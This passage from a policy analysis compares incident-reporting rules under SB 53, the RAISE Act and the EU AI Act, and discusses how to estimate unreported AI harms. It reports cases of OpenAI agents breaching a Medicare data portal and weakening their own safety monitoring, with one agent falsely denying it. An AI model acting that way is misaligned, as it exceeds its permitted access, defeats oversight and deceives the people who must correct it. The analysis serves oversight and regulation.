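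Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an amendment has postponed its duties until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A different article already requires all developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these models sets the reporting deadlines, but signing the code is voluntary.

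| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | The four events above | The same four events | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harms |
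| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An annual anonymised summary from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No routine publication |
| Near misses | Only serious deception of the developer | Only serious deception of the developer | Generally not, apart from some cybersecurity breaches |

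These laws mostly follow the narrow approach that Gailmard and colleagues recommend, which makes them manageable for regulators. But they require reports of few of the events that would help an assessor estimate a rare risk. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a law limited to deaths and injuries will leave out most of the available evidence.

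California's deception clause is an important exception because it covers a dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt. It also leaves the developer a lot of discretion in deciding whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

None of these laws requires an incident report to state how much people use the model, so the reports alone will not give failure rates. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. If a faulty update gives harmful advice in 10,000 conversations, an engineer looking for the cause may count one incident, while an assessor estimating the harm needs to count all 10,000. A good report would state both numbers and the total number of conversations that used the update.

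### OpenAI's voluntary disclosures

OpenAI has published more about its agents' failures than these laws appear to require. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, 2026. Other developers can use such descriptions to test their own agents for the same faults, even if the cases caused little harm.

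The 19 cases do not give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and it can only publish those it found. Most of the cases date from May or June. The agents may have misbehaved more often in those months, or OpenAI may take several months to find, investigate and publish a case, so many from the summer would not yet have appeared.

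One of the most serious incidents shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

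A delay of around three months is far longer than any of the deadlines in the table, although those usually start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, not when it happens. The owner of a breached system needs to know quickly so that it can close the weakness and check what happened to its data. A report to a regulator in California would not have alerted Australia. SB 53 might not have required even that report, because nobody appears to have been injured and the direct effects were minor.

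In October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The false denial resembles the deception described in SB 53, but the law required a report only if the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would find that hard to judge without knowing why the agent acted as it did. A rule that covered any deceptive interference with monitoring in real use would be easier to apply, and regulators could assess the risk after receiving the report.

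### Failures that nobody reports

Automated monitoring misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Wei and Heim note that some developers still have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always ask what happened.

A developer with two separate sources of reports can estimate how many failures both sources missed. Suppose that in one month its monitor finds 60 leaks of private data and users report 40, with 20 leaks on both lists. The monitor found half of the leaks that users reported. If it also found half of all leaks, there were about 120 in total. The two lists contain 80 different leaks, so both sources missed about 40.

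Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two sources find failures independently. If obvious leaks are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is higher than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any leak that neither users nor the monitor could detect.

Some harms can't be detected in individual cases. Suppose 1% of people develop a certain health problem each year, and a chatbot's advice raises this to 1.1% among its 10 million users. The advice causes 10,000 extra cases a year, but 100,000 users would have had the problem anyway. Neither the patients nor their doctors can tell which cases the chatbot caused, so there may be no incident reports.

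To find such a harm, a developer would have to compare groups of users instead of waiting for reports. It could give the old version of the chatbot to one random group and the new version to another, then ask both about their health a year later. With about 160,000 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate of harm from 1% to 1.1%. But the developer would have to suspect this harm in advance, and enough people would have to agree to share their medical information.
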